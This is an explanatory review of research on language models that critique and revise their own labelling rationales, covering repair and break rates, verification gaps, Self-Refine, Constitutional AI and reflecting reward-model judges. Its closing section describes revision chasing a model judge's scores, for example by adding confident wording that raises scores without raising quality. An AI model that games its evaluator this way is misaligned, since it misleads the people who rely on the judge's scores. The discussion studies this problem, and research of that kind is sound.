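# Does Having a Model Critique and Revise Rationales Make Labels More Correct or Only More Persuasive?

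## What it means to critique and revise a rationale

Developers often use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to label items by whether a comment breaks a forum's rules, which of two answers is better, or whether a piece of code works. They often also ask for a rationale, a short text that gives reasons for the label. Some then have the model criticise and rewrite that rationale, hoping to catch mistakes made the first time.

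There are roughly three views of what critique and revision achieve. The first is that revision removes errors, so the labels are correct more often. The second is that it mainly makes the rationale read better and sound more confident, without making the label more likely to be correct. The third is that the result depends on what information the critic has. Deciding between these views requires a standard of truth, so evaluators use a reference label, which they take from an answer key, an automatic checker or agreement among experts and hide from the model.

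### One comment, step by step

Suppose a gardening forum has the rule "No insults aimed at other members", and someone posts: "Only an idiot prunes roses in July. I should know, I did it last year." The forum's moderators agree that the comment may stay, because the writer is mocking their own mistake. "Allowed" is therefore the reference label. A model that has to reach its own verdict might go through these steps:

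1. Draft. The model reads the rule and the comment and labels the comment a breach. Its rationale is that the comment calls another member an idiot.
2. Critique. A new instruction asks for errors in the rationale. The model writes that no other member appears in the comment, and that the second sentence points back to the writer.
3. Revision. With the rule, the comment, the draft and the critique all in front of it, the model rewrites the rationale: the writer is making fun of their own pruning and attacks nobody else.
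4. Final label. The model labels the comment again and allows it.

Here the revision corrected a wrong label, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that. If the draft had allowed the comment, the critique might have objected that the first sentence insults everyone who prunes in July, surely including some members, and the final label might have been a breach. That objection is not obviously weaker than the one in step 2. In both versions the model worked only from what it already had, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. External feedback comes from outside the model, such as a test result, a retrieved document, a moderator's remark or the reference label itself.

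Alternating critique and revision, which can run for several rounds, goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), where it was applied to chatbot replies. In the same work, a model also labeled preferences by picking the better of two replies under a written principle, and those labels were used to train another model. Critique is also applied to the output of model judges. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers systems in which one model evaluates another judge's scores, rationales or critiques, and *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes Meta-Rewarding, a method in which models critique their own evaluations.

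Safety classification is similar to the rose example. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), a study of moderation on Reddit, gave ChatGPT a community's written rules and a text, and asked for "safe" or "unsafe" with no reasons. The classifier in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) also takes a written policy and a piece of content, but it returns its reasoning along with the verdict. OpenAI's examples are a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to screen out fake reviews. Developers also use rationales as training data, where one model writes the reasons and another learns to reproduce them. Not all of these systems include a separate critique step, but a developer could add one to each.

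### Where the label sits

Whether revising a rationale can affect the label depends on how the system connects the two. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the main options as probabilities. Let *x* be the item, *y* the label and *z* the rationale. In explain-then-predict systems, the model draws *z* from p(*z* | *x*) and then *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *z*), so the label depends on the rationale. In predict-then-explain systems, it draws *y* from p(*y* | *x*) and then *z* from p(*z* | *x*, *y*), so the rationale depends on the label. Some systems generate both together. When the rationale is revised, it also matters whether anyone reconsiders the label afterwards, which gives three arrangements.

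In a rationale-first setup, the model writes a rationale *z* for an input *x*, then assigns a label *y*. If a critique turns *z* into *z′*, the model samples a new label from p(*y* | *x*, *z′*). Any edit to the rationale can change the label, in either direction.

In an open-label arrangement, the model labels first and then writes its reasons, but the revision step may overturn the label. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested several prompts that reopen an answer, some by having the model answer again and others by having it choose KEEP or CHANGE for the old answer. A model that is allowed to change its answers may change few of them. On 1,319 school arithmetic problems, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right both before and after revision, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model replied KEEP 869 times, and the procedure defaulted to KEEP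 in another 432 cases.

In a fixed-label arrangement, revision changes the rationale but not the label. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) uses this arrangement. The model outputs a label only once, when it first answers the question *x* with *y*. It then writes an explanation from *x* and *y*. In each later round, it receives feedback on the current explanation, either its own written critique or a list of the input words that mattered most to the answer. The model writes a new explanation from *x*, the same *y*, the old explanation and the feedback.

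Revision in this arrangement therefore cannot change label accuracy, however good the critique is. Accuracy is the share of items on which *y* equals the reference label, and revision leaves *y* unchanged. This is not an objection to Wang and Atanasova's method, because they were trying to make explanations truer to the model's actual reasons, not to raise accuracy. But a developer who revises rationales under fixed labels and finds them much improved has learned nothing about whether the labels are right. When a label is wrong, the revision either strengthens the case for the error or, if the critique is candid, leaves a rationale that visibly fails to support the label, which gives a reader the chance to object.

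The position of the label can matter even when the text of the rationale stays the same. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, trained models to predict from health records who would develop Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. A generator that already knew the correct label wrote the training rationales, and a clinical expert who reviewed a sample rated them highly for medical accuracy. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen future patient above a randomly chosen control, with 0.5 for guessing. Here is what happened when the same rationales came before the label, after it, or not at all:

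| Base model | Label only | Rationale, then label | Label, then rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

Su and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the training rationales were written by someone who knew the answer, whereas the trained model has to write its own before it has an answer and then base its label on what it wrote. The experiment had no critique step, so it is evidence about where to place the rationale, not about revision. Still, it suggests that putting good reasons before a label won't necessarily improve the label.

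### Four things that revision can change

A label is correct if it matches the reference label. A rationale is sound if its statements are true and support the label, and faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to that label. Its persuasiveness is how much it increases a reader's acceptance of the label, whether right or wrong.

The research literature draws slightly different distinctions. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, and plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning. They stress that a plausible explanation can be unfaithful, factually wrong, or both. Sun adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people towards a goal, such as a more accurate decision. Plausibility is similar to persuasiveness, which concerns whether people end up accepting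 the label, but people can rate an explanation as coherent without being persuaded by it.

The rose comment can illustrate each of the four properties changing while the other three stay the same. The examples have to be artificial because, in practice, the four tend to change together.

A revision can correct a label without making the rationale any truer. For example, a draft might call a comment a breach because it "names another member", and the revision might allow it because the writer "apologises at the end". Both reasons are false, but the revised label is correct. If readers find the two reasons equally believable, and neither influenced the model's choice of label, only the label's correctness has changed.

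Suppose a revision makes a rationale sounder but leaves the label as "allowed". The draft says the writer is joking about a mistake from two years ago, and the revision corrects this to last year. This removes a false statement, but the date had no influence on the label, and few readers would have checked it.

Faithfulness is harder to see from the text. Suppose that deleting "I should know" from the comment would flip the model's label, but deleting "I did it last year" would not. A draft rationale that quotes "I did it last year" is true, relevant and convincing, but it is unfaithful because the label didn't depend on that phrase. Revising it to quote "I should know" makes it faithful and leaves it equally true and convincing.

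A revision can make a rationale more persuasive by changing only its tone. Suppose the model wrongly labels the comment a breach because "it insults people who prune in July", then revises the rationale to "on a careful reading of the full context, the comment clearly insults people who prune in July". The claim and the label are unchanged. If more moderators now accept the label, the revision has done harm, and checking only the label would not reveal it.

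So an improvement in one property is not, by itself, evidence of an improvement in another. For instance, readers may prefer revised rationales whether the labels became more correct, became less correct or stayed the same.

### The break-even rule

Label correctness is the simplest of the four to calculate. The repair rate, *r*, is the share of initially wrong labels that revision makes right, and the break rate, *b*, is the share of initially right labels that revision makes wrong.

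The same reviser can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how accurate the labels were initially. If *r* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05, revision corrects 30% of wrong labels and spoils 5% of right ones. With 1,000 comments and an initial accuracy of 80%, revision corrects 60 of the 200 wrong labels and spoils 40 of the 800 right ones, so accuracy rises to 82%. With an initial accuracy of 90%, it corrects 30 of the 100 wrong labels and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls to 88.5%.

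In general, let *a* be the initial accuracy. After revision, the right labels are those that were right and survived, *a*(1 − *b*), plus those that were wrong and got repaired, (1 − *a*)*r*. Subtracting *a* gives

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ab*

which is positive exactly when

*a* < *r* / (*r* + *b*).

For the rates above, break-even is 0.30/0.35, or about 85.7%.

Several researchers published this rule in 2026 under different names. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, presents it as an exact accounting identity, and Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, applies it to models that face a doubtful user. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), which covers financial question answering, states it in terms of the miss rate *m*, the share of required facts that an answer omits or gets wrong. Repair is worthwhile when *m* is at least *d*/(*f* + *d*), where *f* is the recovery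 rate and *d* is the damage rate. Substituting *m* = 1 − *a* gives the version in terms of *a*.

Revision helps only if *r*/*b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With only two possible labels, changing a wrong label always repairs it and changing a right one always breaks it. A reviser that changed labels regardless of correctness would therefore have *r* = *b*, and would lower the accuracy of any labeller that is right more than half the time. At 90% initial accuracy, *r* must be nine times *b* for revision to break even. Reitich notes that this multiplier rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a break rate above 1/19 (about 5.3%) lowers accuracy even if revision repairs every error.

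Zhang's counts illustrate the rule with real models. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and GSM8K is the set of school arithmetic problems on which OLMo-3-7B never changed its answers. The break-even column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Repair rate | Break rate | Break-even | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
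| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right ones to wrong. Its rates are close to those in the worked example, and its initial accuracy was above the break-even point. Olmo-3.1-32B was worse at correcting wrong answers, but its accuracy rose because it changed only 40 of its 2,807 right answers to wrong. The smaller Llama changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong and still gained 25.5 points, because it started with so few right answers.

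That last case suggests that a large gain may reflect a poor first attempt as much as a good critic. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confident First, Reflective Second* that, if *r* and *b* are fixed, the gain from revision shrinks by *r* + *b* points for each point of initial accuracy. In their experiments on questions about videos, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the gain from −0.3 to +0.5 points on one benchmark, while the first answers stayed at about 60% correct.

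The same arithmetic applies to repeated revision. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the two rates as constant from round to round and derives an upper bound on accuracy. With *r* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05, a labeller that starts at 80% goes to 82%, then 83.3%, then 84.1%, while one that starts at 90% goes to 88.5%, then 87.5%, then 86.9%. Under constant rates, accuracy converges to the break-even point, here 85.7%, so a labeller that starts above it loses some accuracy with every round.

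The identity holds only if evaluators score the same items by the same standard before and after revision. The rates describe a particular procedure on a particular set of items, and Reitich warns against reading them as fixed traits of a model. Two accuracy figures are also not enough to calculate the rates. Reitich reworked a 2024 result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revising its own work. The model must have broken eight more answers than it repaired, but it could have repaired none of its nine errors and broken eight right answers, or repaired all nine and broken seventeen.

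The way software reads answers can also distort the results. An evaluation program has to extract the label from the model's text, and it usually scores an unreadable answer as wrong. If the first reply runs out of space before stating a label and the revision states the correct one, the program records a repair, although the model's answer may not have changed. If the first reply states the correct label and the revision is cut off, the program records a false break. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) compares the same models and tasks under two sets of prompts, one of which tended to cut replies short. Switching between them changed the apparent effect of revision from harm to gain. Evaluators therefore need to count unreadable answers separately, before and after revision, or *r* and *b* will partly measure formatting.

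## The case that revision makes labels more correct

When most of the first labels are right, revision improves accuracy only if it fixes wrong labels at a much higher rate than it breaks right ones. Anyone who expects revision to help therefore has to explain how a model could recognise its own mistakes without outside help. The usual explanation is that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

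### From checking to correcting

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing it.
2. A model can check a draft only once the draft exists.
3. So a model that rereads its draft can find out something it didn't know while writing, namely whether the draft passes the check.
4. A model that finds this out will change the drafts that fail and keep the ones that pass.

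If all four hold, more labels are right after revision than before.

Satisfiability problems are a standard example of problems whose answers are easy to check. The task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Take the clauses "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". If a draft makes all three variables true, the first two clauses hold and the last one fails. Reading the clauses once reveals the error, and changing B to false fixes it. With 30 variables there are more than a billion possible assignments, but checking any one of them still takes a single pass through the clauses.

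Rereading a draft gives the model no outside evidence, because the model derived the draft from the same item. The model does gain the result of further computation, much as a person gains something by adding up the same column of figures twice.

The argument is harder to make for labelling than for satisfiability. Checking whether "breach" is the right yes-or-no label for a comment is the same task as deciding whether the comment is a breach, so a bare label gives the model nothing easier to check, though a rationale might. For example, if the rationale includes the claim that the rose comment calls another member an idiot, the model can search the comment for another member and find none. But checking a claim that the tone is hostile on balance is about as hard as labelling the comment from scratch. The argument therefore holds for labels only if the rationale contains claims that are easier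 to check than the label itself, and if the label changes when those claims turn out to be false.

The case also depends on the model responding well to what it finds. A model may notice a real error and replace it with another, or may mistakenly see an error in a sound draft. When there are only two labels, a model that detects a wrong label can correct it by switching to the other, but when the answer is a number, the model still has to work out the right one.

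### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the premise that checking is easier into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let *f* be the model that produces answers, and let *J*(*f*) be their average true score, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A verifier *g*, which does not see the true scores, rates each answer. A weighting rule *w* then uses the ratings to favour some answers over others, for instance by dropping every answer below a threshold. Writing *f*[*w*(*û*<sub>*g*</sub>)] for the answers after weighting, the generation-verification gap is

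gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*<sub>*g*</sub>)]) − *J*(*f*).

When *f* and *g* are the same model, the gap is what the model gains by filtering its own answers. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the distance between the model's average score and the best possible score.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60 of 100 samples. As a verifier, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60% across all the samples to 77% among those it keeps. The gap is this 17-point gain, and the relative gap is about 43%, which is the gain divided by the 40 points that separated the model from a perfect score. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however strict it was.

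Language models from 2023 and 2024 became more accurate by filtering their own answers on some tasks but not on others. On school and competition mathematics, most medium and large models gained from filtering when they wrote out their reasons before scoring, while the smallest models gained nothing. On factual questions, Qwen-2-72B, the largest model in its family, was right 41% of the time, and filtering changed its accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this, since a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

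Song and colleagues got a more surprising result on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check by going through the rows, columns and blocks. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering added 17 points, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. So a given model may be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle. Repeating the process also had limits. When they retrained models on the models' own filtered answers to mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

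The factual result may not hold for every fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, so for a time checking was easier than answering, though for most models this gap closed with more training. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as well. If the same happens when a forum changes its rules, a model could draft a label under the new rule and then approve a rationale that relies on the old one.

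Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, dispute the premise that models can check answers more easily than they can produce them. They had models answer each question several times, then choose the best of their own answers. If checking is easier, the chosen answer should be right more often than one picked at random. In 54 of 56 comparisons, covering mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following, they found no statistically significant improvement. Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 42.5% for a random answer to 36.6% for the chosen one.

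This objection is serious, but it supports a weaker conclusion than "models cannot check". Choosing among samples helps only when some are right and others are wrong, which leaves little room for improvement in a model such as GPT-4-turbo, whose randomly chosen answers were already right 93.6% of the time on the arithmetic. The strongest models in the study mostly chose slightly better than chance, though the differences were not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the wrong candidates with sillier ones, such as the right answer to a different trivia question, and the models then chose much better. So the models could generally tell good answers from bad ones, but they had trouble with the mistakes self-critique has to catch, which are their own and therefore tend to seem plausible to them.

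Both studies had models select among finished answers, so neither measured revision directly. But for any task with more than two possible answers, selection is the easier part of revising, so a model that can't select well has little chance of revising well.

### Early results from 2022 and 2023

*Self-Refine*, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), did more than any other experiment to popularise revision. One model wrote a draft, gave itself feedback, rewrote the draft, and repeated the cycle. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, but the gains varied widely between tasks. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons, and its original replies won 25.4%. On school arithmetic, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's didn't change.

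GPT-4 had little room to improve on the arithmetic, but GPT-3.5 started at 64.1%, so a ceiling can't explain the whole difference. A preference rating can also rise with any change that raters like, while an arithmetic score rises only when a wrong answer becomes right. Jiang and colleagues reran five of the *Self-Refine* tasks and found some gains that had little to do with the feedback. In one task, the model had to write a sentence containing a list of keywords. It tended to extend its earlier sentence each round, often ignoring the feedback, and the score kept rising. When the models compared their refined outputs with the earlier ones, they preferred the refined version only slightly more than half the time in four tasks and less than half the time in the fifth.

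*Constitutional AI*, from a few months earlier, is similarly limited as evidence about correctness. Bai and colleagues wanted to make a chatbot's replies less harmful, and they scored each version with a preference model, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which reply people would choose. Harmlessness scores rose with each of four revisions, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. They had no reference label for harmlessness here, and they warned that the preference model's scores become less reliable as they get higher.

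Bai and colleagues also compared revisions that followed a written critique with revisions the model made directly. The critiques helped smaller models but made no noticeable difference for larger ones, although the scores with critiques were always slightly higher. When they read samples from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, they found its critiques sometimes reasonable, but the critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revised replies were still generally less harmful.

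That result counts against the argument from checking. If the critique is often wrong and the revision improves anyway, the model probably isn't improving because it found the error. More likely, the request to remove harmful content tells the model what kind of change to make, and almost any change of that kind raises the score. Labels are different because no general instruction like "be less harmful" tells the model how to correct a wrong label.

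Bai and colleagues measured label accuracy in a separate experiment on 438 pairs of replies, after deciding which reply in each pair was better. Larger models picked the better reply more often when they reasoned step by step first. This supports writing a rationale before a label, but the experiment involved no critique. When the researchers later used step-by-step reasoning to produce training labels, it pushed the model's probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%.

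### Easily checked tasks in 2026

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the argument by comparing tasks that differ in how easily a model can check its answers. They tested five models without outside feedback. The tasks included 234 satisfiability problems, about 500 open-ended and 400 multiple-choice reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), and 200 expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

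On BBEH and HLE, each model went through three steps. It answered the question, wrote a critique of its answer, and then answered again with the critique in front of it. The BBEH critique prompt told the model not to assume that the answer was right or wrong, to flag only specific errors, and to reply "No errors found" if there were none. On the satisfiability problems, the model checked and revised in a single reply, so there were only two steps. Accuracy before and after revision, in percent, was:

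| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
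| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Every model improved on satisfiability, and the weakest one nearly doubled its accuracy. On multiple-choice BBEH, the format most like labelling, two models got slightly worse, two improved by about four and six points, and Gemini Pro gained one point, which was not statistically significant.

Stav and colleagues also counted how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. They give these as shares of all questions, which makes the damage look small where few answers were right to begin with. Converted into repair and break rates, in percent, their counts look like this:

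| Model | Satisfiability: repair / break | BBEH, multiple choice: repair / break | HLE: repair / break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 / 6 | 12 / 35 | 10 / 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 / 0 | 20 / 38 | 12 / 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 / under 1 | 11 / 8 | 17 / 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 / under 1 | 27 / 23 | 19 / 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 / 0 | 25 / 3 | 16 / 27 |

The results in the satisfiability column are what we would expect if the argument is right. The models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, presumably because a correct assignment satisfies every clause, so there is nothing to criticize.

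Accuracy also rose in the HLE column, but the pattern there is very different. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 22 of the 200 questions correctly. After revision, only 5 of those were still right, but 22 others had become right, for a total of 27. A model that could recognise its correct answers would have kept more of them. This looks more like a second guess, which can raise accuracy when the first was nearly always wrong. Only DeepSeek and Flash Lite had statistically significant gains on HLE.

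Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, score each of BBEH's 23 tasks for how easy its answers are to check. Tasks with easier-to-check answers tended to gain more from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the score and the average gain (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). The average gain also correlated with how much reasoning a task needs (0.54). It was nearly uncorrelated with the accuracy of the first answers (0.05), so the pattern does not simply reflect how much room the models had to improve.

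Revision raised scores by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying and 10.1 points on counting objects. It lowered scores by 4.3 points on recommending films and 3.4 points on detecting sarcasm, and it had almost no effect on choosing the funniest cartoon caption. Deciding whether a forum comment is an insult seems closer to detecting sarcasm than to counting objects. The correlation has exceptions. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic-grid puzzles, which the two scoring models had ranked as harder to check than most. The correlation was also significant for only three of the five models taken separately.

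Differences between the prompts leave some doubt about where the gains came from. On satisfiability, the revision prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one, and the first prompt did not. Stav and colleagues made sure that the revision prompts added no new facts about the task, but instructions on procedure can help just as much. On the open-ended BBEH questions, the first prompt described the model as a "short-answer engine", while the later prompts asked it to examine its reasoning. Part of the gain may therefore come from getting the model to reason more carefully, which a better first prompt might have done without a draft or critique.

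Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with resampling. Revision used two or three model calls per question, and the same models could have used those calls to make independent attempts and take a vote.

### Refining against resampling

The simplest way to use extra computation is self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. If self-consistency does as well as critique and revision with the same amount of computation, the critique isn't contributing much.

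Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, compared the two on mathematics problems. Their method starts with eight independent solutions. Each solution goes through four rounds, and in each round the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it, and corrects it. The eight final answers then go to a vote. They also ran a version without the critique step, in which the model corrected the solution directly. Here are the accuracies, in percent, for two models on two of the five tests:

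| Model and test | One answer | Vote of eight | Refined without critique, then vote | Refined with critique, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 35.0 | 39.5 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 26.2 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 7.5 | 12.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 |

Refinement beat voting in all four rows, but Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods did not use equal compute. Each refined solution takes 13 model calls, one for the first draft and three in each of four rounds, so the full method makes 104 calls, compared with 8 for voting.

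How much this matters depends on the row. More votes make the result settle on the model's most common answer, so they can't help when that answer is wrong. Bilal and colleagues also found that extra samples add little variety. On one competition test, going from 2 samples to 32 raised the number of distinct lines of reasoning only from about 1.2 to 2.5. It's hard to believe that 96 more votes would have taken Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29% to 58%, but they might well have closed the 2.6-point gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500.

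The critique itself accounts for a small part of the improvement, adding between 1.2 and 2.4 points in the four rows. The smaller model achieved nearly all of its gain over voting without it. Bai and colleagues found something similar in their larger models, where rewriting produced most of the improvement. These results support the claim that a second pass can make answers more correct, though it takes more compute. They give only modest support to the idea that it works because the model finds and names its errors.

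### Judges that reconsider their verdicts

Preference labels are a more direct test because each label is a choice between two replies. Developers train reward models to make these choices, then use the choices to train chatbots. Two projects from 2026 had reward models recheck their own choices.

In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that first picks the better reply with a single token, A or B. The judge's confidence is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts. If the difference is at least 5 (odds of about 148 to 1), the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge writes a short comparison of the replies and gives a final verdict.

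Zhu and colleagues also ran the judge with reflection on every pair to measure its effect. On RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgments, reflection corrected 77 more verdicts than it made wrong. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can look beyond differences in style, the net gain was 1,233 correct verdicts.

Zhu and colleagues first trained the judge, Qwen3-14B, on the correct verdicts for three sets of labelled pairs, the largest with about 80,000. They then applied reinforcement learning, which rewarded the judge when its final verdict matched the reference label and penalised it otherwise. Each pair appeared twice in that stage, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B, so that the judge couldn't succeed by always repeating its first verdict. Without this training, reflection raised the same model's average accuracy over three tests from 71.9% to 73.8%.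 With only the first stage, the gain from reflection was 0.4 points.

The net corrections also look more impressive than they are because the training rewarded the reflection and the final verdict, but not the first verdict. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model without the forced first verdicts, and tested it with and without reflection. The third test, JudgeBench, contains questions with objectively correct answers, many in coding and reasoning. The figures are accuracy in percent.

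| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, first verdict | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 |
| CAMEL, after reflection | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 |
| Comparison model, no reflection | 91.2 | 83.5 | 62.9 |
| Comparison model, after reflection | 90.0 | 84.0 | 74.2 |

On RM-Bench, where CAMEL made its 1,233 net corrections, the comparison model reached 83.5% without reflecting. Most of those corrections therefore seem to make up for weak first verdicts that different training could have improved. On JudgeBench, however, reflection added 11.3 points to the comparison model, more than on either of the other tests. As with satisfiability, the benefit was largest where the judge had something definite to check.

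*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a judge compare rationales instead of rewriting them. For each pair of replies, the judge writes eight analyses, each with a verdict. The system picks the analysis with the highest confidence, measured on the least probable tenth of its tokens, and the judge compares each of the other seven with it. The analyses that win their comparison vote on the final verdict.

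This judge, too, learned from reference labels. Its training set had about 13,700 labelled pairs of replies and 3,400 pairs of analyses. In each pair of analyses, one had led to the right verdict and the other to the wrong one, and training treated the first as better. An analysis that reached the right verdict for a bad reason would still have counted as better, so the judge learned which rationales tend to accompany correct labels, and some of those rationales may be unsound.

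For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over four tests was 72.7% before training and 73.5% after ordinary preference training. Adding the pairs of analyses to the training raised it to 75.2%, and having the judge compare analyses at test time raised it further to 76.4%. Adding the pairs therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement over ordinary training.

Qin and colleagues also ran a comparison with matched computation. They gave a judge with ordinary training 15 votes, to match the calls ReflectRM needs for eight analyses and seven comparisons. The judge averaged 73.6%, 2.8 points less than ReflectRM, and the extra votes added almost nothing to its score. This is better evidence against plain resampling than the mathematics results, although ReflectRM benefited from different training as well as a different procedure.

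The ReflectRM paper also tested ordinary critique and revision, in which the judge reviews its first judgment and updates it. Averaged over two tests, RewardBench and RMB, this scored 78.0%, while a single judgment from the jointly trained model scored 80.3% and the full ReflectRM procedure scored 81.9%. Critique and revision did worse than a single judgment even though the judge had been trained on thousands of examples of good and bad analyses.

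## The case that revision mainly makes rationales more persuasive

Critique and revision can seem to work without making any labels more correct. In *Self-Refine*, revision raised preference ratings a lot but hardly changed GPT-4's arithmetic score. People who think revision mainly makes rationales more persuasive believe this is what usually happens, because revision adds whatever the critic scores highly, and most of that has little to do with whether the label is right.

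### The score-chasing argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A critic gives higher scores to rationales with certain features, such as detail, tidy structure or a confident tone.
2. Those features accompany true reasons and correct labels only some of the time.
3. The reviser rewrites the rationale to answer the critic's comments, so each draft has more of those features than the last.
4. Over repeated rounds, the critic's score therefore rises faster than the rationale's true quality.

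Getting from there to persuasiveness takes a further assumption, namely that whatever raises the critic's score also sways the people who read the rationale.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the gap in step 4. Let *J*(π) be the average true quality of what a system π produces, and let *Ĵ*(π) be the average score it receives on the same scale. The gap is

*g*(π) = *Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π),

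and revision has widened it by *g*(π) − *g*(π₀), where π₀ is the system before any revision.

Steps 1 to 3 do not guarantee step 4. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that overrates every output by the same number of points. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is right, and the gap between the given score and the correct one never changes. The gap widens only if the critic overrates the revised drafts by more than it overrated the first one.

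Suppose a rationale's true quality is the number of true reasons it contains, and the critic gives one point for each true reason and one for each confident phrase. If a reviser adds "clearly" in every round, the gap between the critic's score and true quality grows by one point each time, whereas adding a true reason leaves the gap unchanged. Adding "clearly" is easier because it requires no knowledge of the item. That makes step 4 plausible, but only experiments can show which kind of change revisers actually make.

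### What critics overrate

Good evidence supports the first two steps. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on systems that rewrite prompts to raise a model judge's scores, describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One service kept claiming memory and never released it. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. A library had passwords written into the code and silently discarded every error, but the judge gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive. The judge's comments on the library addressed the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling the judge to look harder would probably not have helped. Wahi picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are.

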